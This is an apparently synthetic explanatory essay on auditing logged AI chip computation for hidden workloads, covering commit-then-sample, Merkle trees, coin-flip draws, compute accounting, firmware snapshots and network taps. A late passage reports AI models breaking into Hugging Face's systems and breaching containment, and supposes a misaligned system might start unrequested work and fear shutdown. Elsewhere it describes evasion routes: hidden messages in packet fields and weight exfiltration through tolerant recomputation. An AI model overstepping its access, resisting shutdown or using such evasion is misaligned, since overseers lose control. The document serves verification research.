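# Auditing logged AI computation for small covert workloads: sampling and the size of logged units

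## What the auditor looks for and where it can be hidden

In an audit of logged AI computation, the operator of a set of AI chips keeps a log of what they computed, and an outside auditor tests whether the log is true and complete. Many papers call these two parties the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. A regulator could audit a company within its borders, and two states could audit each other under an agreement about AI development. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for such monitoring, covers both cases. The methods are still new, and the mechanisms described in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) vary in maturity and need more research and testing before two governments could rely on them.

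An operator with 1,000 chips has 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 chip-hours available over a 30-day audit period. Suppose the operator hid a job of 720 chip-hours by describing it falsely in the log or leaving it out. The job is 0.1% of the total, equal to one chip running all month or the whole cluster running for 43 minutes. To rerun everything, the auditor would need a second cluster of the same size for another month. The question is whether the auditor can find the job with less computation.

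### The computation and the record of it

The chips are accelerators, processors built to do the arithmetic of AI fast and in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA or similar products from Google and AMD. Their use is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running an input through the weights once is called a forward pass. When a chatbot writes an answer, each forward pass typically produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Using a finished model in this way is called inference. Training is the process that sets the weights. Accelerators run forward passes on training data, calculate how to change the weights to improve the outputs, make those changes, and repeat this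 thousands or millions of times. The same accelerators can do both inference and training. Shavit points out that even training for a useful purpose and training for a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector learns little from looking only at the machines.

Rules about AI often count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPU-hours do not convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, partly because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speeds of NVIDIA's A100 accelerator as 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. At the 16-bit peak, 720 GPU-hours come to about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, and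 the whole month's 720,000 come to about 8 × 10²³. A US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times what this cluster could do in its month. Counting in GPU-hours keeps the example simple but doesn't show how hard each chip worked.

The covert job is small but can still answer many requests. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day with a model of roughly 13 billion weights. At that rate, the job's 720 GPU-hours are enough for about 2.5 million requests, or about 25,000 with a model a hundred times larger.

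Operators have good reasons to refuse to let an auditor read the log, though that would be the obvious way to audit it. A log detailed enough to check includes the model's weights, the training data and code, and customers' inputs, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Less detailed information is sensitive too. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, a commentary that applies lessons from arms control to AI, an inspector who sees chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic could work out how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national-security work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the same conflict as a trade-off between transparency and security.

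Cryptographic hashes ease the conflict. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. The operator can hand over the hash of a record today without revealing the record. When the operator hands over the record itself next month, the auditor can recompute the hash and see whether the operator altered anything in between. A hash handed over in advance for this purpose is called a commitment.

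In Cankaya's design, the auditor receives only hashes. The operator keeps the readable evidence and brings the parts that the auditor challenges into a secure facility. The auditor therefore cannot browse the log for entries that look odd. The operator may attach labels ("these hashes belong to one customer request"), which the facility can confirm, but the auditor has little other information for deciding what to challenge, so it mostly draws at random.

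Shavit and Cankaya both assume that the operator is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that cheats only if it expects to keep looking compliant. A high enough chance of detection may therefore deter it.

### In the log or missing from it

The operator may log the covert job under a false description. For example, it might report 720,000 GPU-hours of answering customers' requests when 720 of those hours went into training a model. Researchers have begun to build test data for this case. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of electrical measurements from an NVIDIA H200 accelerator in which periods of training occur within a workload declared as serving.

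Alternatively, the operator may leave the job out of the log. The operator then accurately reports 719,280 GPU-hours of other work and omits the 720 GPU-hours that the job used.

The auditor can use random sampling to catch the false description. The auditor picks entries, the operator supplies the evidence behind their hashes, and the secure facility reruns the computation to see whether it gives the logged result. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of entries are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% probability of finding at least one, however large the log is, provided that checking a false entry always exposes it. With one entry per GPU-hour, the facility would rerun 3,000 of the month's 720,000 GPU-hours, which is about 0.4% of the total and about four times the size of the job the auditor is looking for.

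The same 3,000 checks cannot detect the omitted job, because they sample only logged work and every log entry is true. Even an auditor that recomputed all 719,280 logged GPU-hours would find 719,280 matches. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents software for proving sampled pieces of language-model inference, states this limit. Its strictest setting checks every piece of a logged inference, but the result is still not "a proof of the amount of physical computation performed".

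To find omitted work, the auditor needs compute accounting, which compares what the hardware could have computed, or did compute, with what the operator declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the auditor verify the registry, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, 720 GPU-hours remain, and the auditor has to ask what the accelerators were doing during those hours.

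Accelerators in real clusters stand idle while they wait for repairs, data or customers. If they were idle for 1% of the month, the honest remainder would be 7,200 GPU-hours, ten times the covert job. Subtraction alone therefore can't show whether the remainder includes hidden work, and the auditor also needs physical measurements. These are coarse at present. In the most favourable case that Kimpson and colleagues studied, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of the machine's capacity, nearly sixty times the covert job's share in the example.

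Even very good accounting does not remove the need for sampling, because a false description of the work leaves the total unchanged. If the operator declares 720,000 GPU-hours and the hardware could have done 720,000, the remainder is zero whether or not the descriptions are true. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their analysis that the declared computation really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this by itself, and they leave the question to other methods, such as running the work again. If 720 of the declared GPU-hours never took place, the auditor subtracts 720 too many, and the remainder is 720 GPU-hours too small.

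The two hiding places overlap somewhat. An accelerator usually processes several requests together, as a batch, and a log entry can accurately describe the requests it lists while omitting others from the same batch. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) counts these unreported requests as covert computation. His experiments showed that batch size generally changes the rounding errors in each output. If the log records the batch size, which takes one extra integer per forward pass, exact recomputation can therefore expose a false value. Recomputation can thus detect some omitted work, where that work affected the results of a logged computation, but it cannot detect a job that ran on its own and has no entry.

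Commercial systems use a similar division of labour to guard against fraud, with no treaty involved. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network in which strangers rent out their machines for inference. It relies on signed receipts to show that both sides acknowledge a job, a public log that nobody can rewrite, and random audits to test whether the machine computed what it should have. According to the paper, none of the three can replace another. A job with no receipt goes straight into a dispute process rather than being treated as one that the random audits missed.

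### Four claims to verify

False entries and missing entries are two of the four problems an auditor would face under a real agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the auditor's task into four subgoals, each to verify one claim. If all four claims hold, the operator cannot have used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the rules.

| Subgoal | Claim to verify | What a violation would look like in the example |
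| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.A | Declared uses took place as declared | 720 GPU-hours of training appear in the log as customer requests |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The log truthfully lists 720 GPU-hours of training that the rules forbid |
| 2.A | The declarations account for all use of known data centres | 720 GPU-hours of work have no entry in the log |
| 2.B | No hidden data centres exist | The 720 GPU-hours ran on chips that the auditor does not know about |

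Audits of logged computation address subgoal 1.A through sampling and recomputation, and subgoal 2.A through compute accounting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic into and out of a data centre, and limits its scope in the same way. It leaves to others the question of which workloads an agreement should permit, and it excludes hidden chips.

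The other two subgoals still matter to the auditor. Subgoal 1.B depends on 1.A, because searching the declared training data for forbidden material proves little if the operator trained on something else. Subgoal 2.B needs different tools, because even a perfect log of one building contains no information about what happens in another. This is why Shavit's proposal includes monitoring of the chip supply chain.

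Baker and colleagues conclude that an operator that wants to stay hidden will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose an auditor has a 95% chance of catching the job if it is misdescribed and a 10% chance if it is missing. An operator that knows this will leave the job out, which makes the chance of detection 10%. Doubling the sample would not raise that chance, so the auditor should improve its accounting instead.

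Small violations under separate subgoals can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, for instance setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the level that matters overall. In the example, the auditor would then look for 360 GPU-hours inside the log and 360 outside it.

The example is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues wrote about. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they warn that methods based on random sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. A covert job equal to one chip's work for a month is a hard test of such methods. Sample size is probably the smaller difficulty, since a few thousand checks are enough in theory. More depends on how often honest entries fail their checks and how little computation the accounting can leave unexplained.

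In outline, the parties to an audit first agree on how small a workload the auditor must be able to catch, and with what probability. The operator logs its computation and hands over the hashes before anyone knows which entries the auditor will pick. The auditor then draws entries at random, and a secure facility recomputes them. How many entries the auditor needs, and how much work it takes to check them, depend partly on how much computation each entry covers. Separately, the auditor compares the log with what the hardware could have done. When something doesn't match, the parties have to work out whether a fault or a violation caused it.

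## Setting the smallest workload the audit must catch

Before an auditor can plan, the parties have to turn a rule such as "catch forbidden training" into three numbers: the smallest covert workload that matters, the required chance of catching it, and the time allowed. In the running example these are 720 GPU-hours, 95% and 30 days. Shavit uses the same three quantities for training runs, and assumes 90% and 30 days when estimating how many chips inspectors would have to examine.

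### From a rule to a target

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval. The audit must catch hidden workloads smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP, because an operator can log part of a run and hide the rest. If it truthfully logs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hides another 2 × 10²⁴, the total breaks the limit even though the hidden part is only a fifth of it. The smallest workload that matters therefore depends on how close declared runs come to the limit. They may come very close. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that a compute threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The parties can either design the audit to catch small workloads or keep declared runs well under the limit.

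Shavit's design can miss training runs that only slightly exceed the limit. Chips save snapshots of a model's weights at random moments, and inspectors look for a snapshot taken after a run passed the limit. An earlier snapshot doesn't prove a violation, because the run could have stopped there legally. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and argues that missing smaller violations may matter little, since a model's error falls at best logarithmically with more computation. Parties who disagree can give inspectors a limit half as large as the real one.

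The time allowed for detection matters because a finished model is easy to copy, and Shavit notes that the weights from a forbidden run can then spread undetectably. To catch a run before it finishes, the auditor has to sample continuously and be able to detect a fraction of the full run.

Catching long runs also requires a lower monthly target. A covert run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread evenly over ten months uses only 10²⁴ FLOP per month. Repeated audits partly compensate for this. If each month's audit had an independent 50% chance of catching that month's part of the run, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 1 in 1,000.

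### Small shares of large fleets

A target stated as a percentage says little until someone converts it:

covert FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × hidden share

The hidden share is the covert workload as a fraction of all the computation audited. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the work reaches. Shavit takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 accelerator with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the example's 720 GPU-hours are about 10²¹ FLOP.

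A fleet of 200,000 such accelerators performs about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 days, and 0.1% of that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about two thirds of the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that Shavit gives for training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. So a fleet could secretly train a sizeable language model even if 99.9% of its computation was as declared. To catch a workload as small as the example's 720 GPU-hours in the large fleet, the auditor would need a target share of 0.0005%, and the number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to that share.

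### What the law counts as large

The thresholds in existing laws give some idea of how much computation governments regard as large. But they were written to trigger duties such as reporting and risk assessment, and none was meant as a target for finding hidden work.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). European Commission guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a model to count as general-purpose at all (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

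Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these duties have applied since August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. The Act calls for updates as technology develops, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to one as of April 2026, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

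California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold, and California's count includes fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. California adopted its law in September 2025. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. An October 2023 US executive order used the same figure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

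These amounts are harder to compare with real activities because developers publish little. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of computation. Auditors can fill some of the gap with the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of data and inference takes about 2.

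Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, such as on examples of a particular task. The rule gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 29 GPU-hours, for fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of data.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If a teacher with 500 billion weights generates 10 billion tokens to train a student with 8 billion weights, the total is about 10²² FLOP, and training the student accounts for only about a twentieth of it. The measured size of the workload therefore depends heavily on whether the teacher's computation counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that it should, along with the computation used to train the teacher. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the teacher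 model it had learned from.

As for frontier training, the 200,000-accelerator fleet could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

| Workload | FLOP | GPU-hours | Share of 1,000 accelerators' month | Share of 200,000 accelerators' month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, as above | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | 0.004% | 0.00002% |
| Covert job in the example | 10²¹ | 720 | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| Distillation, as above | 10²² | 7,300 | 1% | 0.005% |
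| EU line for general-purpose models | 10²³ | 69,000 | 10% | 0.05% |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 218,000 | 30% | 0.15% |
| EU line for high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | almost ten months' work | 5% |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 69 million | eight years' work | 48% |

The GPU-hours all assume 40% utilisation. Generating text often runs at less than that, so the distillation figure is probably low.

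An audit that can catch a workload using 0.1% of the large fleet's monthly computation would easily catch a covert run at either of the two highest legal thresholds. The distillation job is 20 times too small for it to catch, and the fine-tuning job is about 5,000 times too small. Shavit accepts that small training runs and fine-tuning are out of reach and that they can do substantial harm. Casper and colleagues warn that modest further development can change what a highly capable model can do. A rule against particular kinds of fine-tuning therefore needs another means of enforcement.

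Developers' own estimates are too rough for targets this small, so the auditor has to count FLOP from the log. The EU guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true value. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that allows an error of up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about fifteen times the large fleet's 0.1% target.

The targets will also need revision. As chips get faster and training methods more efficient, a given capability takes fewer GPU-hours, so workloads below a fixed target can produce more capability each year. Erben and colleagues add that training computation has become a weaker guide to capability, because models now gain capability from extra computation while answering and from data that other models generate.

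### Several operators, one target

Suppose ten operators, each running one site with 1,000 accelerators, together hide 7,200 GPU-hours in a month. If the whole job ran at one site, it would be 1% of that site's monthly computation, and about 300 random checks there would have a 95% chance of finding it, assuming that checking a false entry always exposes it. If the job is split evenly, each site hides only 0.1%, and 300 checks at one site have a 26% chance of finding any of it. With 300 checks at each of the ten sites, the chance that at least one check finds part of the job is again 95%.

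Random sampling works well against splitting a workload across sites if the auditor covers every site and treats the results as one audit, but poorly if each site has its own auditor and only some sites are audited.

Multiple sites are a bigger problem for compute accounting, because their allowances add up. If each site may leave 7,200 GPU-hours unexplained, ten sites may together leave 72,000. To keep the total at 7,200, the parties would have to cut each site's allowance to 720.

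Shavit proposes treating all operators as one large operator that owns the world's chips. This takes many more inspections, and Shavit thinks it feasible only for the largest runs. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate allowed for growth, since ten million chips was over five times the world's stock in 2022, but it needs updating as the stock changes.

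The legal definition of an operator has to cover companies that split a workload between them. Casper and colleagues let one developer include several legal entities in formal partnership, so companies with a contract between them can't each stay under the threshold. That definition may be too narrow for a treaty because, as Shavit points out, a government could make several of its companies contribute to one run, with or without a contract. It would then be safer to pool computation by state.

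### How high the chance of detection must be

The required chance of detection depends on what the operator stands to lose. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. They thought this was a fair description of many companies and of much politics and diplomacy. The covert adversary falls between two older models in cryptography. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious party may do anything. Protecting only against semi-honest parties is often not enough, but protection against malicious ones was often too inefficient to use.

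They measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε, meaning that whenever a party tries to cheat, the others detect it with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies give ε = 9/10. Auditing a random part of a log works on the same principle.

The detection probability applies only when there is cheating to find. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party that cheats 1% of the time, which no protocol can catch more than 1% of the time. Likewise, a 95% target means a 95% chance of detection in a month that contains a covert workload. In the other 5% of such months, the workload goes undetected and the cheater keeps whatever it gained.

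For deterrence to work, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

Suppose a covert job would be worth $200 million to an operator and exposure would cost it $1 billion. Any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter the operator, and 95% is far more than the auditor needs. If the job is worth $1.5 billion, even certain detection would not deter it, so the parties would have to raise the penalty rather than add checks.

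The operator must also expect to bear the cost of exposure. If it expects to pass off three detections in four as hardware faults, the expected cost of a detection falls from $1 billion to $250 million, and the required chance of detection in the first case rises from 20% to 80%. False alarms make that excuse more believable, so they weaken deterrence even when the sampling is good.

Current fines punish breaches of other duties, but they show roughly how large a penalty might be. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its global turnover and remove a model from the market (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million. New York's fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a 95% chance of detection, a $1 million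 fine on its own deters only cheating worth less than $950,000, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Reputation may matter more to a large company than a fine of that size.

Usually no court can fine a state for violating an agreement, so the penalty for being caught is whatever the other side does in response. A government that wants to save the agreement may prefer to do little.

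Some cheaters may not care about exposure. A state that already plans to leave an agreement loses little if the auditor finds its covert work a few months early. Detection still warns the other parties, but in such cases its speed matters more than its deterrent effect.

We have assumed so far that the operator decides to cheat and bears the consequences. The problem is harder with a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, because it might start work on the operator's machines that nobody there asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. The incident shows that a system can take serious actions whose consequences its developer,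 not the system, will bear, though it does not show that the model weighed the risk of exposure and ignored it.

A system that wanted to keep running might fear detection, since its developer could shut it down. But nobody knows how to measure how much shutdown would matter to it, so relying on the inequality here would be unwise. Penalties can still lead the operator to monitor its own systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment and what they changed afterwards.

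For this threat, the target has to be based on the harm the hidden work could do, and both the workload and the time allowed to detect it may need to be small. A model running on eight accelerators uses the example's 720 GPU-hours in less than four days, so an audit that reports at the end of the month could be more than three weeks late.

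## Logging computation so that it cannot be rewritten later

An auditor who checks 3,000 entries out of 720,000 learns something about the other 717,000 only if the operator could not correct the log after finding out which entries the auditor would check. Audit designs therefore follow a fixed order, known as commit-then-sample:

1. The operator's machines, or devices attached to them, capture evidence of the computation as it runs.
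2. A program or device hashes the evidence.
3. The auditor receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the readable evidence.
4. The parties draw entries at random.
5. The operator opens the drawn entries by bringing the evidence behind them into the secure facility.
6. The facility hashes this evidence again and compares the results with the hashes from step 3.

Recomputation starts only if the hashes match. In Cankaya's design, an operator fails the challenge if it cannot produce the evidence or if the evidence gives a different hash. An honest operator therefore needs good backups, because the auditor can't tell whether a missing record was lost by accident or destroyed deliberately.

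### Why the commitment comes first

If the sample were drawn before the operator committed to the log, the operator would need only 3,000 true entries, and the audit would provide no information about the rest. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models that run on many strangers' machines, avoids this by computing the audit positions only after every machine has posted its commitments.

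*Seal, Then Sample* applies the same order within a single piece of inference. In a test with TinyLlama, a small language model, the software sealed the boundaries of all 47 chunks of the computation. It then proved seven chunks correct, two that it always checks and five drawn from the other 45. This took 277 seconds, whereas proving all 47 took 1,256. A false chunk among the 45 had only an 11% chance of being drawn, but the operator could not lower that chance, because the software had sealed every chunk's boundaries before the draw.

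The auditor can also hide that an audit is under way. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends questions to a commercial AI service while posing as an ordinary customer. The service returns each answer with a commitment to its logits, the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens. The auditor then immediately reveals its identity and demands a proof. The service has committed by then, so it can't give the auditor special treatment. The method covers only the auditor's own requests, so it could not find the covert job in the running example.

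Until an operator commits to its logs by handing over their hashes, it can compose a false record that is consistent throughout. Handing over the hashes hourly instead of monthly cuts the time it has to do this from up to a month to at most an hour.

### Opening one entry without the rest

The operator could hand over one hash per entry. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 720,000 entries take up about 23 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to a single hash.

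Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this leaves two, and then one, called the root. The operator gives the auditor only the root. To reveal entry 3 later, the operator supplies that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor, who never sees the other seven entries, hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, which should produce the root. If the operator had changed entry 3 in any way, the result would be different.

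The number of hashes needed to open an entry grows slowly with the size of the log. For 720,000 entries, each opening takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and 3,000 openings take less than 2 megabytes. The root also fixes the order of the entries. The operator should also commit to the number of entries, because the auditor needs to know the range to draw from.

Hashes hide long records well, but an auditor can guess very short ones. Cankaya and colleagues consider a log with a separate hash for every token a model outputs. There are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so an auditor could hash all of them in advance and look up each logged hash. Even if each hash covers several tokens, a specialized chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations in a month. The team calculates that this is enough to recover meaningful text of up to about seven tokens, and recommends at least ten tokens per hash. Protecting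 the operator's confidentiality therefore requires a minimum size for each separately hashed piece of data.

### A draw that neither party controls

An operator that chose its own sample would make the audit worthless. The auditor could choose instead, and once the hashes are fixed this would not weaken detection. But the operator might fear that the auditor would use its choices to study particular customers or particular hours. A coin-flip protocol protects both parties:

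1. The operator and the auditor each pick a random number and exchange hashes of the two numbers.
2. Both then reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree.

If the operator picks 1011 and the auditor picks 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party picked at random. Without the exchange of hashes, whoever revealed second could choose a number that gave the result they wanted. In practice, the numbers would be hundreds of bits long, and a published program would turn the result into a list of 3,000 positions in the log.

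The party that reveals second can still work out the result and then refuse to reveal its own number. Under the agreement, this has to count as a failed audit. Shavit treats refusals in general this way and compares them with refusals in financial audits, where failing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

Cankaya and colleagues use coin flips to fill in random fields in network traffic rather than to draw audit samples, and their devices prepare the numbers in bulk beforehand. For an audit draw, both sides can pick their numbers early but must not reveal them until the log is fixed. *VeriLLM* uses a verifiable random function instead. The holder of a secret key computes a number that nobody else can predict, along with a proof that they followed the formula.

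### What an entry must contain

An entry can be checked only if the facility can repeat the computation from it. Cankaya lists the properties that affect the exact result of a calculation on an accelerator. Adding the inputs and outputs to these properties gives roughly the following entry for a piece of inference.

| Field | What the operator records | Why the auditor needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
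| Inputs | The prompt and any attached files | The rerun starts from them |
| Outputs | The tokens the model produced | The facility compares them with the rerun |
| Model identity | A hash of the exact weights, in the number format used | A compressed copy of a model gives slightly different results |
| Software version | Versions of all libraries, plus any custom code | Software determines the order of additions, which affects rounding |
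| Hardware | The type of accelerator and how the operator split the model across several | Both affect rounding |
| Time | When the work ran and on which accelerators | The auditor can compare it with the arrival time of the hashes |
| Batch size | How many requests each forward pass processed together | It affects rounding and can change at every pass |
| Random seed | The starting value for random choices between tokens | Without it, the facility can't repeat those choices |

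According to Cankaya, batch size is the only numerical property that changes from moment to moment during inference. To reduce the logging work, the operator can record the weights, software and hardware once and refer to that record in thousands of entries. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider publishes a hash of its model when the service starts, so it can't change its claim about which model it was running after a challenge.

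Training needs a longer record, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data, the settings (including the random seed) and copies of the weights saved during the run. An inspector can then check the training between two copies without starting from the beginning.

Different computations sometimes produce the same tokens, particularly in short answers, so an entry can include traces of the model's internal activity as stronger evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a log for catching providers that secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise. For each token, the provider records the 32 most active "features", which are patterns that a public tool extracts from the model's internal activity. Each record also includes the model's name and hashes of the prompt and the answer.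 The records form the bottom level of a Merkle tree, and the auditor then opens the records at random positions.

### Who captures the evidence

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the operator handed over the hash, but not that the record was true or complete. An operator can commit to a false log, and every entry opened later will still match the hash.

Recomputation and compute accounting test whether the log is true and complete. Both are easier if some of the evidence comes from a source the operator doesn't control, and designers have proposed two such sources.

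| Source | What it records | Whom or what the auditor must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's own log | Any detail the operator writes down, including each forward pass | The operator, until other checks confirm the entries |
| Chip firmware | The weights in an accelerator's memory at random moments | The chipmaker that signs the firmware, and inspections for tampering |
| Network taps | All data that crosses the cluster's boundary | The auditor's own hashing device, and physical security that rules out other connections |

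**The operator's own log** is the cheapest and most detailed source. Often only the operator knows which software version ran or how many requests shared a batch. *IMMACULATE* relies on the server's own records and shows that a provider motivated by cost does best to commit to the true logits of the model it runs. It is reasonable to assume that motive for a company that might save money by serving a cheaper model, but the assumption helps less against a state that wants to hide a project and doesn't mind the expense.

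In Shavit's design, weight snapshots are taken by the accelerator's **firmware**, the built-in code that controls the chip at a low level. The firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights from memory into the operator's storage and computes a hash. It keeps the hash in on-chip memory that only it can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the auditor trusts and must wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. The snapshots must be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load other weights just beforehand.

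Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. In the example, 1,000 accelerators would produce about 3,000 snapshots in the month. The covert job's 720 GPU-hours equal 30 days on one chip, so on average three snapshots would fall within it. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, whether the job ran on one chip all month or on the whole cluster for 43 minutes. To have that chance of examining a snapshot from the job, the auditor would have to collect the hashes from every chip and have the operator explain every snapshot. Even then, a snapshot reveals the job only if the operator can't account for the weights in it, so a job that used a declared model for a forbidden purpose would look normal.

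Snapshots also slow the work down. They would interrupt a training run on all 1,000 chips about 100 times a day, and the other chips might have to wait each time.

The auditor has to trust that the chip runs the right firmware. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and Shavit notes that NVIDIA used this feature to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. But an operator keeps its chips in its own building, and an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections. Inspectors therefore have to examine a random sample of chips for damage. Shavit also warns that a chipmaker might collude with an operator, which matters most when the operator is a powerful state.

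Purpose-built monitoring hardware would be more secure but slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that accelerators with such hardware built in would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the hardware.

**Network taps** copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every link between a cluster and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. It hashes the traffic's contents in groups of packets, the small pieces in which networks carry data, and sends the auditor only the hashes.

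The device also has to stop hidden messages, which a sender could put in the freely chosen fields of data packets or in the timing between packets. It overwrites those fields with values from the coin-flip protocol and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The two parties don't need to trust the same chip. The auditor supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The operator might suspect it of leaking secrets, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the processor sent nothing else. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. Cankaya favours this approach partly because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with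 extremely simple chips.

A tap at the boundary captures what enters and leaves, which makes it harder to get the results of a covert job out of the building, but it doesn't show the computation inside. Cankaya and colleagues found that some information could still leave within the model's answers if the later recomputation tolerates small differences. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, they estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to get a very large model out in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage.

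The design also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other connection exists. Nobody has yet tested the complete device, but its parts have been better tested. According to Cankaya, the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and capture its network traffic, under rules that require such records for legal audits.

### The manifest

A tap receives a stream of bytes that mixes customers' requests with file transfers and maintenance commands. It starts a new hash after a fixed number of packets, even in the middle of an answer. A hash from a tap therefore does not, on its own, correspond to anything an auditor would want to check.

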